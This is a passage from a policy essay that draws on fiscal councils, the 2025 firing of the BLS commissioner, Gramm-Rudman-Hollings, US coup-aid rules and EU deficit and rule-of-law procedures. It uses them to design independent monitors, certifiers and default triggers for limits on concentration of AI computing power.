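Councils depend on four protections: appointment terms that outlast a government, funding that a minister can't cut in retaliation, a legal right to data, and freedom to publish. The European Commission's *Capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) shows how uneven these protections are. Ireland pays its council from a central fund without an annual vote, under a ceiling that rises with inflation. Croatia's council has a right to data but reports receiving important information only days before its opinion is due. It also spent less than half its 2024 budget, largely because it may hire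 only civil servants on civil service pay. France's council may publish only at certain times.

The table compares the two best-known councils with the one that Hungary created in 2008.

| | US Congressional Budget Office | UK Office for Budget Responsibility | Hungary's council, 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leadership | Leaders of the two chambers of Congress | The finance minister, but a parliamentary committee can veto | Parliament, from nominees of the president, the central bank and the audit office |
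| Term | 4 years | 5 years | 9 years, not renewable |
| Who can remove them | Either chamber of Congress | The minister, but the committee can veto | Parliament, for cause |
| Funding | Annual vote | Set by the Treasury for several years | Annual vote |
| Data | Legal right | Legal right | Legal right, within two weeks |
| What the government must do with its findings | Nothing | Use its forecasts or explain why not | Nothing |

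The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has lasted half a century with modest legal protection because it is protected by its reputation, which took time to build. Kopits notes that the office was widely accepted as impartial only well into Jimmy Carter's presidency, once it had been as critical of a Democratic government as of a Republican one. A monitor of AI power would probably need a similar period to build its reputation, which is a reason to set one up before anyone needs its figures.

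Congress can still sidestep the Congressional Budget Office. In 2025 the office estimated that a large tax and spending law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans instead measured the law against a different baseline, which treated extending expiring tax cuts as costing nothing. A trigger should therefore specify the method of calculation as well as the monitor.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a stronger position because it took over the official forecast from the Treasury, but a government can still act without asking it for a forecast. In September 2022 ministers announced large tax cuts with no OBR forecast, and investors sold British government bonds. A 2024 law created a small trigger for measurement by requiring the office to report on policies that cost at least 1 percent of GDP in a year, whether or not the Treasury asks.

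Under a comply-or-explain duty, a government must follow its fiscal council's assessment or say publicly why it disagrees, so elected politicians keep the decision. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide version in 2017, and a 2024 directive includes one. The explanations may arrive late and attract little interest. Austria's government, which replies under a voluntary commitment, took more than two months to respond in 2024, and its council reported no meaningful media coverage.

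### Whether councils make budgets more honest

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, tested the effect of councils in 27 EU countries. They measured optimism as the forecast a government made the year before a budget minus the estimate it published the year after. Forecasts of the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments) were about 0.7 percent of GDP less optimistic where a council existed.

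Countries with councils may differ in other ways, so the researchers also compared each country with itself over time. They controlled for shocks that hit all of Europe and for each country's debt, economic conditions and fiscal rules.

| Outcome | Estimated difference when a council exists | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism of growth forecasts | 0.3 points lower | Easily |
| Optimism of primary balance forecasts | 0.7% of GDP lower | Yes |
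| Size of errors in primary balance forecasts, in either direction | 1.1% of GDP smaller | Less likely (significant at the 10% level) |
| Compliance with spending and balance rules | 1.1% of GDP better | Less likely (significant at the 10% level) |

The third result is large, about two-thirds of the average error. The compliance result is based on 35 national rules, with compliance measured by how far the outcome was from the limit. This result weakens after adjusting for errors in the budget forecast, which suggests that councils improve compliance largely by making forecasts more realistic.

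Fiscal councils may have improved growth forecasts less than budget forecasts because banks and international bodies also forecast growth, so a ministry that strays too far from them stands out. Few outsiders can forecast the budget, so without a council the ministry's figures have little competition. The same reasoning suggests that an AI monitor would add most where only companies hold the data.

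Beetsma and colleagues also found that stricter fiscal rules were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts. This fits Goodhart's law and suggests that an independent monitor is most needed when the trigger has serious consequences.

The main objection to these findings is that governments that already intend to be disciplined may be the ones that create councils, which would make a council a sign of discipline rather than a cause. Comparing each country with itself over time partly answers this, because a country that has always been thrifty cannot produce the result. It doesn't help if a country becomes thriftier and creates a council at the same time, as many did after the 2008 financial crisis. The usual remedy is to find a factor that led countries to create councils but had no other influence on their budgets. Beetsma and colleagues looked for such a factor and could not find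 one.

Fiscal councils that the EU pressed governments to create would be a better test, because those governments did not choose to have them. But there were too few for a reliable answer.

*¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?* (Marcano, Sánchez and Puente, 2024) compares each of 15 countries that have a fiscal council with a weighted mix of countries without one, chosen so that their finances followed the same path before the council began. In the simplest comparison, over the several years after the council began, the primary balance improved by 1.9 percent of GDP more in the countries with councils. After adjusting for income, inflation and the quality of democracy, the estimate fell to 1.5 percent and could have been due to chance. Another statistical method gave a clearer improvement of 1.8 to 2.6 percent, but most of the estimates, including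 those for public debt, showed no significant effect. With so few countries, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Even a perfect twin matches a country only on its past, so this method cannot rule out a sudden change of political mood either. *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, calls for more analysis of whether councils work.

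On this evidence, councils probably make budget forecasts more accurate, but nobody has shown convincingly that they reduce deficits. The finding on accuracy matters more for triggers, because a monitor's job is to get the number right. The lack of convincing evidence on deficits is a reason not to expect accurate numbers to produce action on their own. Alonso and colleagues report that about 60 percent of advanced economies broke their own debt rules between 2009 and 2019.

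### Hungary in 2010

Hungary's council had longer terms than the CBO or the OBR, and parliament elected its three members unanimously, but the council lasted less than two years. The fullest account comes from George Kopits, who chaired it and was therefore a party to the dispute.

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. That November the council said the draft of the government's first full budget did not show in enough detail how the main figures followed from the economic assumptions, according to MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). The council also found the medium-term projections far too optimistic because they overestimated how much a new flat income tax would help the economy.

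A Fidesz member then proposed cutting the council's funding to almost nothing. The government went further and had parliament abolish the council's staff, replace its members and narrow its task to a broad opinion on the annual budget. The official reason was to save money. A council without legal power relies on outsiders to defend it, but objections from newspapers, academics and investors made no difference.

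At about the same time, the government tried to remove the governor of the central bank. It failed because the European Central Bank objected and EU treaties protect central bank governors. The council and the central bank had both annoyed the government, but only the bank had protection that the Hungarian parliament could not repeal. Kopits thinks that probably only similar EU standards could have saved the council.

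The new council later gained a veto over the budget, which the old one never had. The president may dissolve a parliament that has no budget by 31 March. The Orange Files' *The Budget Council* points out that members appointed under one majority could help to bring down a government formed by another. Giving a monitor more power without protecting its independence can allow whoever appointed it to use that power against their opponents.

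Hungary's fiscal council now does well on some measures. In 2024 it had a legal right to full data, and the government published a reply to its opinion within two weeks, much faster than Austria's government did. But the council had fewer than four full-time staff and borrowed most of its experts from the central bank and the audit office, whose heads sit on the council. It held no press conferences that year, and it does not usually estimate what policies cost. A comply-or-explain rule has little effect if the council seldom says anything that the government would need to explain.

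Outsiders could still check part of Hungary's finances after 2010. The European Commission kept forecasting its deficit, and the EU's statistical office kept reviewing the official figures. But Hungary lost the quick, public costing of individual bills, which needs staff inside the country with access to ministry data.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the country's employment and inflation figures. On 1 August 2025, it reported weak job growth for July and sharply cut its earlier estimates for May and June. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the report.

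McEntarfer was in the second year of a four-year term, but the law lets a president remove a commissioner early. The accusation was implausible. The commissioner has no role in producing the estimates, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). The Daily Herald reported that the commissioner sees them only when they are final, two days before release, and that the revisions brought the figures closer to other sources, such as the payroll company ADP.

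Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer, the economist E.J. Antoni, had suggested publishing the jobs report less often (Axios, *There's no good replacement for government data*, 2025). The White House withdrew the nomination because Antoni lacked the votes in the Senate (Bloomberg Law, *White House Pulls Antoni's Nomination for Head of BLS*, 2025). A long-serving deputy ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics for a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert from the bureau's own staff. A few hours earlier, the bureau had announced its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal (Mutikani, Reuters, 2026).

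Nobody has found evidence that the bureau changed its figures to please the president. Stayathomemacro's *Trust in Numbers* reports that McEntarfer said in early 2026 that people should still trust the figures, because the same career staff were producing them. Dismissing the head of the agency did not give the White House control of the numbers, since many people compile them by published methods and the head cannot alter them.

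The bureau has suffered more from shortages of staff and money. It lost many experienced staff in 2025, and more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It reduced the sample of prices behind the main inflation index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It could not collect data for October's unemployment rate during a 43-day government shutdown, so the monthly rate is missing for the first time in the survey's history. The economist Heidi Shierholz argued in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that whistleblowers would expose any tampering, but that withholding resources might do more lasting damage.

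Private data can reveal a large distortion in the jobs figures but are a poor replacement for them. ADP's data, for example, cover only the payrolls it has access to. GAO has reported suggestions that the bureau supplement its surveys with administrative records, such as those from unemployment insurance. Using these records would also make the figures harder to fake, because employers and state governments create them for other purposes.

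Argentina's government corrupted its inflation statistics. In 2007 it replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and reported inflation fell well below what shoppers could see. The government later fined private economists who published higher estimates. But the economist Alberto Cavallo, working in the United States, collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation nearly three times the official rate. He could do this because the prices were public, but outsiders have no similar way to look up how many chips a company used in its last training run.

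### Candidates for monitoring AI

No existing body has all four protections as well as the data to measure frontier concentration.

Competition authorities have the best legal powers to get data from companies. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships, and it published a staff report a year later. But the law bars it from publishing trade secrets, so outsiders can't check everything it sees. It also brings cases against the same companies, which may influence what it chooses to measure, and it has lost much of its independence from the White House.

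Government AI security institutes have more technical skill. Staff at the UK's institute test models before release, usually under voluntary agreements that a company could decline to renew. The institute began in 2023 inside a government department, with no law to protect it. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" and narrowed its focus without needing a vote in parliament. A government that hopes to attract AI investment, or buys AI systems itself, may also dislike a report that one supplier has become too powerful.

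The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, is harder for any one government to capture. It has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country. But it cannot demand data, and its main task is to summarize existing research once a year. A trigger with a lead time of months would need more frequent figures.

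Private groups work faster. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power are already the closest thing to a public series on frontier concentration, and METR tests how well AI models perform long tasks on their own. Both are non-profits, and both have disclosed difficulties with their independence. Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of its problems. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs access to their models. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text.

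| Candidate | Funding | Access to data | Legal powers | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition authorities | Public, usually an annual vote | Can demand company records | Strong | Also bring cases; may answer to the government |
| Government AI security institutes | Public, through a department | Mostly voluntary | Few or none | Their governments promote and buy AI |
| UN scientific panel | UN secretariat support | Published research | None | Members may have ties to governments or companies |
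| Epoch AI | Mostly grants, some paid projects | Public records and estimates | None | Companies can be clients as well as subjects |
| METR | Donations | Voluntary access to models | None | Depends on companies' goodwill |

These bodies have different enough weaknesses that each could make up for what the others lack. A competition authority, or a new statistical office with similar powers, could collect the figures by law and publish totals and market shares. Epoch AI could compare those totals with chip sales and satellite images of data centres, much as ADP's figures provide a check on the jobs report. Companies' own reports would be a useful input, but a rule that relied on them alone would have the same flaw as a budget rule that relies on the finance ministry's forecast.

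Fallback capacity needs a different monitor, because the institution being tested is often a ministry or a public hospital. More than 150 countries have an audit office, and these offices are used to inspecting reluctant government bodies. An audit office could run the unannounced drills in which radiologists read scans without AI, if it hired doctors to judge the results.

### Several monitors in several countries

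A figure is harder for a government or company to suppress if several countries measure it. Suppose three monitors each have an independent 20 percent chance of being captured within ten years, and the rule uses the median of their figures. The median is safe unless at least two are captured, and the chance of that is about 10 percent (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). With five monitors, the risk falls to about 6 percent.

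A captured monitor can still change the result when the honest figures are close to the threshold. If two honest monitors put a company's share of computing power at 22 and 24 percent and a captured one reports 5, the median is 22 and the company remains above the 20 percent threshold. If the honest figures are 19 and 22, the median falls to 19 and no response is triggered. Publishing all three figures would at least show that one monitor's figure is far from the other two.

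The calculation also assumes that the monitors fail independently, but three allied governments may all give way to the same pressure. As with paired indicators, each monitor needs its own data source. One country might require cloud companies to report their customers' use, a second could collect chip makers' sales records, and a third could measure data centres' electricity use. These measure different things, so the results would not match exactly, but a company would find it hard to falsify all of them consistently.

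Duplication costs little by the AI industry's standards. Ireland's fiscal council had a budget of about €913,000 in 2024. A monitor with engineers and satellite images would cost many times more, but still far less than a single large data centre.

A monitor can also fail by not publishing, as happened when the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not release some figures for October 2025. If a trigger depends on one published figure, a government can disable the trigger by cutting the survey's budget. The rule should therefore name a substitute figure in advance, preferably from a monitor in another country, to be used if the official figure is more than, say, 60 days late.

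## Who declares the threshold crossed

A monitor's figure has no effect until a certifier declares that it crosses the threshold. A trigger can fail at this step even when nobody seriously disputes the facts. American officials once avoided applying a rule on military coups by declining to say whether a coup had happened, and European finance ministers stalled a rule on deficits by failing to reach a majority.

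### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act

In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings budget law. It set yearly limits on the federal deficit, falling to zero in 1991. If ordinary laws did not meet a year's limit, automatic spending cuts called a sequester would make up the difference.

The procedure separated measuring from certifying:

1. The Congressional Budget Office and the White House's Office of Management and Budget estimated the deficit and the cuts needed from each programme.
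2. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, reviewed their work and reported the final figures to the president.
3. The president had to order those cuts unless Congress passed savings of its own.

The Comptroller General seemed a good choice of certifier, with a 15-year term and a staff of auditors. The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. That July, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the U.S. Supreme Court held the arrangement unconstitutional because Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution. The Court reasoned that deciding the cuts was executive work, and that Congress may not keep the power to dismiss an officer who does it. Congress had never dismissed a Comptroller General, and Justice Blackmun, who dissented, thought it unrealistic to call the officer subservient to Congress.

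The law's fallback, in case the courts objected, required Congress to pass the cuts itself, so the trigger was no longer automatic. In 1987 Congress made the cuts automatic again by giving the final decision to the director of the White House budget office, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Congress also raised the limits and moved the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993, as the Heritage Foundation's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* recounts.

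| Fiscal year | Limit in the 1985 law ($ billion) | Limit in the 1987 law ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

In early 1989 the White House forecast a 1990 deficit of less than $100 billion, which would have met the limit. The actual deficit was more than twice as large. Part of the gap came from rescuing failed savings institutions, which cost nearly $60 billion that year, and from a recession that began in July. But the budget office also had a strong reason to be optimistic, since a forecast above the limit would have forced the president to cut programmes, including defence.

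The law also tested only a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year, so no one had to act if the deficit grew later.

By autumn 1990, meeting the next deficit limit would have required cuts of more than $80 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* describes how Congress instead replaced the deficit limits with caps on annual spending and a requirement to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. The new rules applied to Congress's decisions rather than to the deficit, which also depends on the economy, so they left less room for convenient forecasts. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*, the 1986 cuts were the only significant automatic spending cuts before 2013.

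A drafter should choose a certifier whom the restrained party cannot dismiss. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings restrained both Congress and the president, and it moved the decision from an officer Congress could remove to one the president could remove. Protecting an officer from both is difficult in the United States, as the FTC's loss of independence shows. A drafter can also write the calculation into the law, for example as an average of the two offices' forecasts, so that the certifier has little left to decide.

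### The coup that nobody declared

Since the 1980s, American spending laws have barred most aid to a government if the military has deposed the country's "duly elected" leader. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) notes that this restriction sets no deadline or format for declaring that a coup has happened.

On 3 July 2013 Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had won an election the year before. It suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. Under the clause, the United States would have had to stop most of its roughly $1.5 billion in annual aid, the bulk of it military. Officials feared that a cutoff would destabilise Egypt and endanger Israel, according to a press report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *U.S. Aid Will Flow To Egypt Despite Coup*.

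Government lawyers reviewed the question and concluded that the law did not require an answer. On 25 July the deputy secretary of state told senior members of Congress that the administration did not plan to decide (the Egypt Independent's *U.S. does not plan decision on Egypt coup*). The next day a State Department spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, said, "We have determined we are not going to make a determination" (Reason's *Obama Administration Won't Call Morsi's Removal a 'Coup'*). Congress later passed a separate provision that allowed conditional aid to Egypt despite the clause.

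A critic writing for the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the administration should have obeyed the law and asked Congress for an exception, as happened with Pakistan in 2001. That would have been better because, although Egypt might have received the same money, members of Congress would have had to vote for it.

Niger shows that the clause can work, though slowly. Soldiers deposed President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. The United States had given Niger more than $500 million in military equipment and training, according to Crisis Group, and had spent over $100 million on an air base there. American officials at first avoided the word "coup", although, as Lawfare explained, whether the law applies depends on the facts, not the label. The State Department made the coup finding on 10 October, 76 days after Bazoum was deposed. It had taken one day to make the same finding in 2021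 about Burma, whose government received little American aid.

Congress had added a waiver since the Egypt case. From the 2023 budget year, the secretary of state could keep a particular programme going by certifying to Congress that this served national security. Officials could therefore admit that a coup had happened without losing every programme, which removed one reason to stay silent. They first used the waiver in 2024, for maritime security aid to Gabon. The waiver can't be the whole explanation, because the department had already made findings against Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso without it.

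The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress should set a deadline for the finding and give independent third parties a role. A deadline would help only if missing it had a consequence. The law could treat the military's removal of an elected leader as a coup if the secretary of state publishes no finding within 30 days. Aid would then stop, and anyone who wanted to continue it would have to use the waiver and defend that choice.

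### The European Union's deficit limit

The EU tells its members to keep their budget deficits at or below 3 percent of GDP. A euro country that stays above the limit can eventually face a fine. Under the original procedure, the members' finance ministers, meeting as the Council, had to approve each of four steps: declaring the deficit excessive, finding that the country had failed to correct it, ordering specific measures, and imposing sanctions. If each vote had an independent 80 percent chance of passing, the chance of reaching a sanction would be 41 percent (0.8⁴).

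*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005) describes the first serious test of the pact. Ministers declared Germany's deficit excessive in January 2003 and France's in June. That autumn the European Commission, which proposes each step, concluded that neither country had done enough. On 25 November it asked the ministers to confirm this and to order both countries to act, the last step before sanctions.

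The motions did not get the required majority. A country could not vote on an order against itself, but Germany could vote on France and France on Germany. Dutzler and Hable blame mutual support among countries that had broken the limit or expected to. The ministers then adopted "conclusions" that suspended both procedures and extended the deadline to 2005. The Commission had proposed the same extension and only slightly larger budget cuts, so the dispute was mainly about whether to take the last step before sanctions.

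The Commission sued. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the conclusions (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004) because the ministers had suspended the procedures on grounds that the rules did not allow. But the court could do nothing about the failed votes, because without a majority there was no decision to annul. The rules contained deadlines, but no decision took effect when they expired, so the ministers could still halt the procedure by failing to decide.

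### Reversing the vote

After the debt crisis that began in 2010, the EU changed its rules so that a proposed fine on a euro country takes effect if ministers fail to agree. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011*, once ministers find that a country has not acted, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of GDP. The fine stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. VoxEU explained at the time that this was a compromise, as Germany had wanted sanctions to be automatic.

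Under reverse majority voting, a sanction takes effect unless a majority rejects it, so a minority can uphold a sanction instead of blocking it. If ten countries have equal votes and seven make a majority, four countries can block a fine under ordinary voting, but under reverse majority voting four can keep a fine from being rejected. If the chance of a majority rejecting each of the four steps were 5 percent, a sanction would follow 81 percent of the time instead of 41 percent. The oil-sharing agreement of 1974 had a similar default, as did the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran, whereas the EU's Article 7 procedure against members that undermine democracy needs near-unanimity for its most serious finding.

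The new rule came closest to producing a fine in 2016. On 12 July ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action, and both countries asked the Commission to set their fines at zero. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Implementing Decision imposing a fine on Portugal* (2016) calculated Portugal's fine at €358.7 million and found no exceptional economic circumstances that justified reducing it. It still recommended cancelling the fine, citing Portugal's past budget cuts and its promises of more. The regulation allowed this after the country made a "reasoned request". On 8 August the ministers decided not to reverse the Commission's proposal, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016).

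Reverse majority voting thus made the Commission's proposal hard to overturn, but the proposal was for no fine. Sacher (2021), in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, drew on 22 interviews with EU and national officials to explain why. Many in the Commission thought fines would hurt weak economies and be impossible to justify to the public. The Commission had avoided fines before. In 2013 it made no recommendation on a fine for Belgium, partly because some of the deficits predated the new regulation. In 2015 it gave France the benefit of the doubt when one measure showed enough effort and another showed a shortfall of 0.2 percent of GDP.

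The officials may have been right that fines were a poor response. Kirchsteiger and Larch (2025), in *The Enforcement Dilemma of EU Fiscal Rules*, argue that fines deter little when a government expects others to rescue it in a crisis. But if a response is too harsh or too useless to carry out, its drafters should change it openly, not rely on the certifier to avoid it by declining to declare the threshold crossed. Dermine and Larch (2023), in *Solving the Enforcement Dilemma of the EU Fiscal Rules*, say that the Commission now makes political judgments while trying to be a neutral enforcer. One of their remedies is to move part of the technical assessment to an outside body, such as the European Fiscal Board, which advises on the budget rules.

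The European Fiscal Board's secretariat already measures compliance separately from these political decisions by the Commission and the ministers. Its *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with four budget rules. Between 1998 and 2021, countries complied in just over half of all cases. The average was 67 percent for countries with low debt and 33 percent for those with very high debt. After 2011, officials tolerated misses of up to 0.5 percent of GDP on two of the rules, and the average miss moved towards 0.5 percent, an example of the cliff effect described earlier.

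The procedure still seems to have had some influence, even without fines. A country's cyclically adjusted budget balance was about 0.5 percent of GDP better relative to the rule in years when it was under the procedure than in other years. Investor pressure may explain part of this difference. Andersson and Jonung (2026) argue in *Growth or Bust* that repeated breaches have weakened the credibility of the whole system.

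The response should therefore proceed by default at every step. Rules that require a final vote to block the response, rather than to approve it, but let one body choose the size of the penalty only move the discretion to that body.

### Keeping an elected override

These lessons suggest a timetable for the 20 percent rule on computing power:

- **Day 0:** The monitor publishes its figures.
- **Day 30:** The certifier, whom neither the government nor the companies can dismiss, must have ruled on whether a company has crossed the threshold. Otherwise the midpoint of the monitor's range decides. A range of 17 to 24 percent has a midpoint of 20.5, so the company would have crossed it.
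- **Day 60:** The inquiry opens unless parliament has voted to cancel it.

The obvious objection is that nobody elected the certifier. An official whom voters cannot remove, even indirectly, would trigger consequences for a major industry, and a default finding would trigger them without any official deciding. The objection is weak when the finding is a count of chips, but stronger when it requires judgment, such as whether a deposed leader was "duly elected" or which companies belong in a market.

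Defenders can reply that elected politicians choose the threshold and the response beforehand and can still cancel the response afterwards. Cancelling it should require a recorded vote, so that members have to answer for stopping the inquiry. In 2016, by contrast, the EU's finance ministers could let the fines be cancelled just by not acting on the Commission's proposal.

A recorded vote is a weak safeguard if the government controls parliament and does not fear the voters. Requiring a two-thirds majority to cancel a response would strengthen the safeguard, but a minority could then keep a mistaken response in force. That risk is tolerable for an inquiry but not for a break-up, which should still need a vote in favour.

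## The European Union's Article 7 and rule-of-law conditionality

The European Union also has rules for responding when a member government undermines its own country's courts or elections. Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the other members to suspend that country's voting rights, but only after a unanimous finding against it. A regulation adopted in 2020 lets them withhold EU money without a unanimous vote. The EU invoked both against Hungary, where voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026 after 16 years in power.

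### How Article 7 works

Article 7 protects the values listed in Article 2 of the treaty, which include democracy, equality, human rights and the rule of law. It has a warning stage and a sanction stage.

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* allows a third of the member states, the European Parliament or the European Commission to begin the warning stage by proposing that there is a "clear risk of a serious breach". The Council, where national ministers meet, must hear the accused country and may send it recommendations. If Parliament consents, four-fifths of the member states in the Council can declare that the risk exists, though the declaration carries no penalty. A chart by the legal non-profit ECNL (2025) shows that the accused country does not count, so a declaration needs 21 of the other 26 member states.

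The sanction stage requires a finding of a "serious and persistent breach". Only the Commission or a third of the member states can propose this finding, and every national leader except the accused country's must agree to it. The Council may then decide by qualified majority to suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote.

If each of the 26 other governments had an independent 95 percent chance of voting against the accused, the chance of reaching four-fifths would be more than 99 percent, but the chance of unanimity would be only 26 percent (0.95²⁶). The real odds are worse, because a government that fears the same treatment has a reason to vote no. Orbán could count on Poland while Law and Justice governed it, and then on Slovakia under Robert Fico.

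Neither stage of Article 7 has a deadline. In Hungary's case this mattered more than the size of the required majority, because the Council never voted even on the warning.

### How the EU withholds money

According to the legal scholar Kirst, the idea of tying EU money to the rule of law began in the Commission's justice department in 2017, when officials recognised that Article 7 was not working. It led to *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020), usually called the conditionality regulation. The regulation covers only rule-of-law breaches that harm the EU budget, or seriously risk doing so, in a sufficiently direct way. A prosecutor's failure to act on the theft of EU grants would qualify, but an unfair electoral map probably would not.

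The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission notifies the government of its concerns.
2. The government replies and may offer remedies.
3. If the remedies are inadequate, the Commission proposes a measure, such as suspending payments or banning new funding agreements.
4. The Council adopts, changes or rejects the proposal by a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

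Two other sets of rules affected more money. One governs the cohesion funds, which mainly support poorer regions, and requires countries to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when they spend the money. The other governed the EU's temporary pandemic recovery fund, which paid countries for completing agreed reforms and investments. The table draws on the Jacques Delors Centre's *Raising the cost of rule of law breaches* (2026).

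| Instrument | What trips it | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7, warning | Clear risk of a serious breach of EU values | A third of the members, Parliament or the Commission | Four-fifths of the other members, with Parliament's consent | Six other members, or Parliament |
| Article 7, finding of a breach | Serious and persistent breach of EU values | A third of the members or the Commission | All the other members, with Parliament's consent | One other member, or Parliament |
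| Conditionality regulation | Breach that threatens the EU budget | The Commission | The Council, by qualified majority | 13 members, or four with over 35% of the population |
| Cohesion fund rules | Failure to respect the Charter | The Commission | The Commission | No other government |
| Recovery fund | Unmet reform conditions | Nobody needs to | The Commission, under a plan the Council has approved | Nobody, because the money waits until the country meets the conditions |

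The recovery fund had the strongest design because it withheld money by default. A government got nothing until it showed that it had met the conditions, whereas under the conditionality regulation money flows unless ministers vote to stop it. A state could treat a dominant AI company the same way by offering it public contracts only while independent tests show that its customers can move to another supplier.

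### Hungary from 2018 to 2025

The European Parliament opened the Article 7 procedure against Hungary in September 2018. The Council had held six hearings by April 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on ongoing hearings under Article 7(1) TEU regarding Hungary* (2024). In November 2025 Parliament voted 415 to 193 for a resolution that described a persistent decline in the rule of law. By Hungary's April 2026 election, the hearings had gone on for nearly eight years without a finding.

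*The EU vs Hungary* (Pőcze, 2026) attributes the delay partly to party politics. The European People's Party, the main centre-right group, protected Orbán for a decade because his party's seats helped the group dominate the European Parliament. Even after Orbán's party left the group in 2021, few governments wanted to risk harsher sanctions.

The financial measures went further. In December 2022 the Council used the conditionality regulation to suspend 55 percent of Hungary's funding under three cohesion programmes, about €6.3 billion. The Commission had proposed 65 percent, but ministers lowered the figure after Hungary made legal changes that the Jacques Delors Centre calls superficial. The Council also banned new EU funding agreements with the public interest trusts that Orbán's government had created to run many universities.

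The Commission then used the cohesion fund rules to block all of Hungary's cohesion money, €21.9 billion, including the €6.3 billion already suspended. Another €10.4 billion from the recovery fund depended on 27 "super milestones", four of which concerned judicial independence, according to Amnesty International Hungary (2025). In total, the EU withheld about €32 billion, less than a fifth of it under the regulation designed to enforce rule-of-law conditions.

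The overlap between the EU's funding conditions made them harder to evade. In 2025 Hungary moved some of its unused funds into other programmes, and members of the European Parliament feared that it was escaping the 2022 suspension. But the Commission told Euronews (2025) that it would not pay out the moved money, because Hungary still did not meet the separate condition on academic freedom.

In December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion of cohesion money to Hungary on the grounds that it had reformed its courts. The European Parliament thought the reforms inadequate and sued. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, found the release illegal, but the judges had not ruled by April 2026. About €17.6 billion was still blocked at that point (Racz, 2026, *€16.4bn of EU funds to Hungary now conditionally unblocked*).

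Under the 2020 regulation, suspended commitments expire after two years, so Hungary lost roughly €1 billion of the suspended money at the end of 2024 and as much again a year later. The deadline puts steady pressure on a government to comply, but a later government cannot recover what its predecessor lost.

### Poland after the 2023 election

Poland had more at stake than that, as the EU withheld €76.5 billion in cohesion funds and €59.8 billion from the recovery fund, mainly because the Law and Justice party had brought the courts under political influence. The Commission had also opened the Article 7 procedure against Poland in 2017, but the Council never used the conditionality regulation against it.

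Law and Justice lost power after the October 2023 election. The new government published a plan for restoring judicial independence, and in early 2024 the Commission unblocked the funds. It closed the Article 7 case that May.

Most of the plan still had to become law. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, sent a central reform of judicial appointments to the disputed Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it, and the new coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto. In 2025 another candidate backed by Law and Justice won the presidency. The Commission had given up most of its financial leverage over Poland before it knew whether the reforms would pass. Withholding the money might not have changed the president's position, though, and would have punished a government that was trying to comply.

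### What changed in 2026

Wahl (2026) reports in *Hungary* that Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament on 12 April 2026, and that Orbán conceded. Turnout was 79 percent, the highest since Hungary became a democracy in 1990.

Nine days later the Court of Justice ruled against a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted what minors could see about homosexuality and transgender people. It found for the first time that a member state had breached the values in Article 2 themselves. The court limited such findings to breaches that are "manifest and particularly serious". The Commission had brought the case as an ordinary lawsuit, so judges can now enforce those values without a vote by other governments. This route is slow, however, as the law had been in force for almost five years by the time of the ruling.

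On 29 May Magyar and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on conditions for releasing €16.4 billion:

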